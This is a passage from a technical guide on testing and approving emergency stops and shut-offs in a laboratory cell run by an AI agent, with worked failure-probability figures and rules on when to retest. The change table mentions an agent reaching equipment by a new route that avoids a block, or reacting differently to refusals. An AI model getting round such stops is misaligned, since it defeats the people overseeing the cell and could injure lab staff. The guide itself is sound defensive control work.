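Measured stopping times can show how much margin a system has, as well as whether it passed. If the limit is 0.5 seconds, thirty stops between 0.30 and 0.32 seconds suggest a comfortable margin. Thirty stops between 0.47 and 0.49 seconds would also pass, but a little brake wear could push later stops over the limit.

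### Faults that develop between tests

Tests on the first day are good at finding wrong wiring and settings, but they can't find a valve that jams six months later. For later faults like this, engineers estimate the average probability of failure on demand, which is the average chance that a protective function doesn't work when it is needed.

Suppose the example cell's leak stop has a single shut-off channel with 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, or about one in 57 years. "Undetected" means that nothing reveals the fault until the next test or emergency. With a test every 8,760 hours, the probability that the channel has failed rises from almost zero after one test to about 0.0175 just before the next. The average is half of that:

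2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.009

The channel would fail in about one emergency in 114. This result depends on several assumptions:

- The failure rate is constant, which excludes early defects and wear in old age.
- Each test finds every dangerous fault, and a repair follows at once.
- Emergencies are rare and occur at random times.
- Nobody leaves the channel bypassed or wires it incorrectly.

The second assumption can easily be wrong. If the yearly test misses 10% of the faults, and those faults remain until the valve is replaced after ten years, the average rises to about 0.017. A test that only confirms that the solenoid clicks could miss far more than 10%.

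IEC 61511 grades shutdown functions by safety integrity level, and level 2 requires an average probability of failure on demand below 0.01. The channel is just below that limit, and a test more than 52 days late would push its average above it.

Faults that can affect both valves, such as corrosion, limit the benefit of installing a second valve in the same line. If the valves failed completely independently, the average probability of both failing on demand would be about 0.0001. But if 5% of the faults affect both valves, those shared faults alone add 0.0004.

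AI-directed operation can also invalidate the assumption that emergencies are rare. If a shut-off is needed once in five years, an average probability of 0.009 of failing when needed means one failure in about 570 years. If the agent's mistakes made the shut-off necessary every week, an emergency would nearly always occur before the yearly test could find a fault. The shut-off would then fail to act about once in 57 years, ten times as often. A site should therefore count how often its protective stops act after the agent takes over.

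The formula covers only random hardware faults. A software error is present from the first day and may cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so a failure rate per hour is of little use for assessing the agent or its E-STOP.

### The cost of testing and the value of partial tests

Thirty stops at ten minutes each take five hours. The 299 stops needed for a 1% limit take about 50 hours, and that many full-speed emergency stops could wear the brakes and gearboxes that the tests are meant to check. A laboratory can reduce this wear by testing the parts of the chain separately.

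The laboratory can test the software hundreds of times against a simulator. Liu and colleagues' simulator reproduces the instrument's queue and the rules on who controls the instrument, so a tester can create a full queue on demand. The simulator can't show whether a real pump stops, so the laboratory still has to test the complete chain, from the button to the equipment. It could run ten of these full-chain tests at the worst-case load and speed and most of the rest at reduced speed.

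Process plants have a similar option in the partial-stroke test, which moves a valve a small part of the way towards closed and back again. It can reveal a jammed valve without interrupting the flow, but not a leaking seat. Suppose a monthly partial test finds 60% of the dangerous faults in the channel above, and the yearly full test finds the other 40%:

0.6 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 730 / 2 + 0.4 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.004

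The partial tests cut the average failure probability by more than half. Many dangerous faults would still go undetected until the full test, so the partial tests can't replace it.

More frequent testing isn't always safer either. Suppose each full test takes the shut-off out of service for an hour while the plant keeps running. The plant then has no protection during the test, which adds to the failure probability:

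| Full test | From undetected faults | From time out of service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.0088 | 0.0001 | 0.0089 |
| Monthly | 0.0007 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 |
| Weekly | 0.0002 | 0.0060 | 0.0061 |

In this case, weekly tests are about three times worse than monthly ones. Testing the example cell when the solvent line is empty can avoid the problem.

### Recording the result and deciding on approval

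The test record should let someone who wasn't there repeat the test. It should include the date, the testers' names, the load, the speed, the recipe, the software and firmware versions, and every measured value, including the worst one. Photographs of the wiring and a saved copy of the robot's settings make later changes easier to spot.

The record also lists who may use each stop and who may reset it, because the two groups often differ. In the example cell, anyone in the room could press the leak stop, but only a trained technician who has inspected the solvent line could reset it.

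The qualified authority can then approve the cell if every hazard has a stop that passed its tests, and should refuse if any hazard has no working stop. In cases between these, it can approve the cell with limits. For example, an arm that needs 0.53 seconds to stop might need only 0.37 seconds at half speed, because its braking time halves. The authority could then allow AI-directed operation at half speed until someone moves the light curtain farther from the arm. The speed limit has to be set in the robot's controller, where the agent can't change it.

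Missing evidence that a stop works is harder to judge than a failed test, because nobody has shown that the stop is unsafe and a manager under pressure may be tempted to carry on. Eurasia Review describes control in this situation as "unverified" and argues that the organisation should have to justify the AI's continued authority. If a hazard could injure someone, the site should treat an untested stop as equivalent to having no stop.

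A site can also approve AI-directed operation in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, advises organisations that use AI agents for cyber defence to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. A laboratory could start with daytime runs on the chromatograph, then add the arm, and finally allow overnight work.

### Changes that require a new test

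A test result applies to the equipment as it was on the day of the test. At least six kinds of change can make it out of date:

| Change | What may be different | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The agent may react differently to refusals, or retry more often | The stand-down drill |
| Tool or permission | The agent may have a new route to the equipment that avoids the block | The tracing, then the drill with a full queue |
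| Firmware | An update may change timings or restore default stop settings | Every test of that device, including the loss and return of power |
| Payload | The arm may take longer to stop, and its brakes have more to hold | The worst-case stops and the brake test |
| Recipe | The chemicals may need a different safe state, or a run may last longer | The safe-state review, then the stop during a running job |
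| Wiring | A button may control different equipment | Every row of the table that uses the circuit |

Eurasia Review would also require a reassessment when an AI's tasks pass to different agents or programs. The laboratory should complete it before the new agent or program receives the additional authority.

The agent's software may not detect when a new recipe makes the existing stop unsafe. Liu and colleagues point out that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't determine whether an experiment is hazardous. A chemist therefore has to review the safe state for each new recipe.

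The site can use the traced connections to limit retesting to what a change affects. A light curtain wired directly to the robot's safety circuit doesn't depend on the AI model, so a model update doesn't require ten more full-speed stops, provided the agent's speed and load limits stay the same. Replacing the gripper does require ten more stops, but not a new drill for the chromatograph's queue.

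Some changes happen without anyone at the site deciding on them, such as when a robot installs an update overnight or an AI provider replaces a model but keeps its name. Before each day's first run, a small program outside the agent's control can compare the current versions and settings with those in the test record. If they differ, the program keeps the agent's permission switched off until someone repeats the affected tests. The program can't detect a heavier gripper or a rewired fan, so a person still has to inspect the cell.
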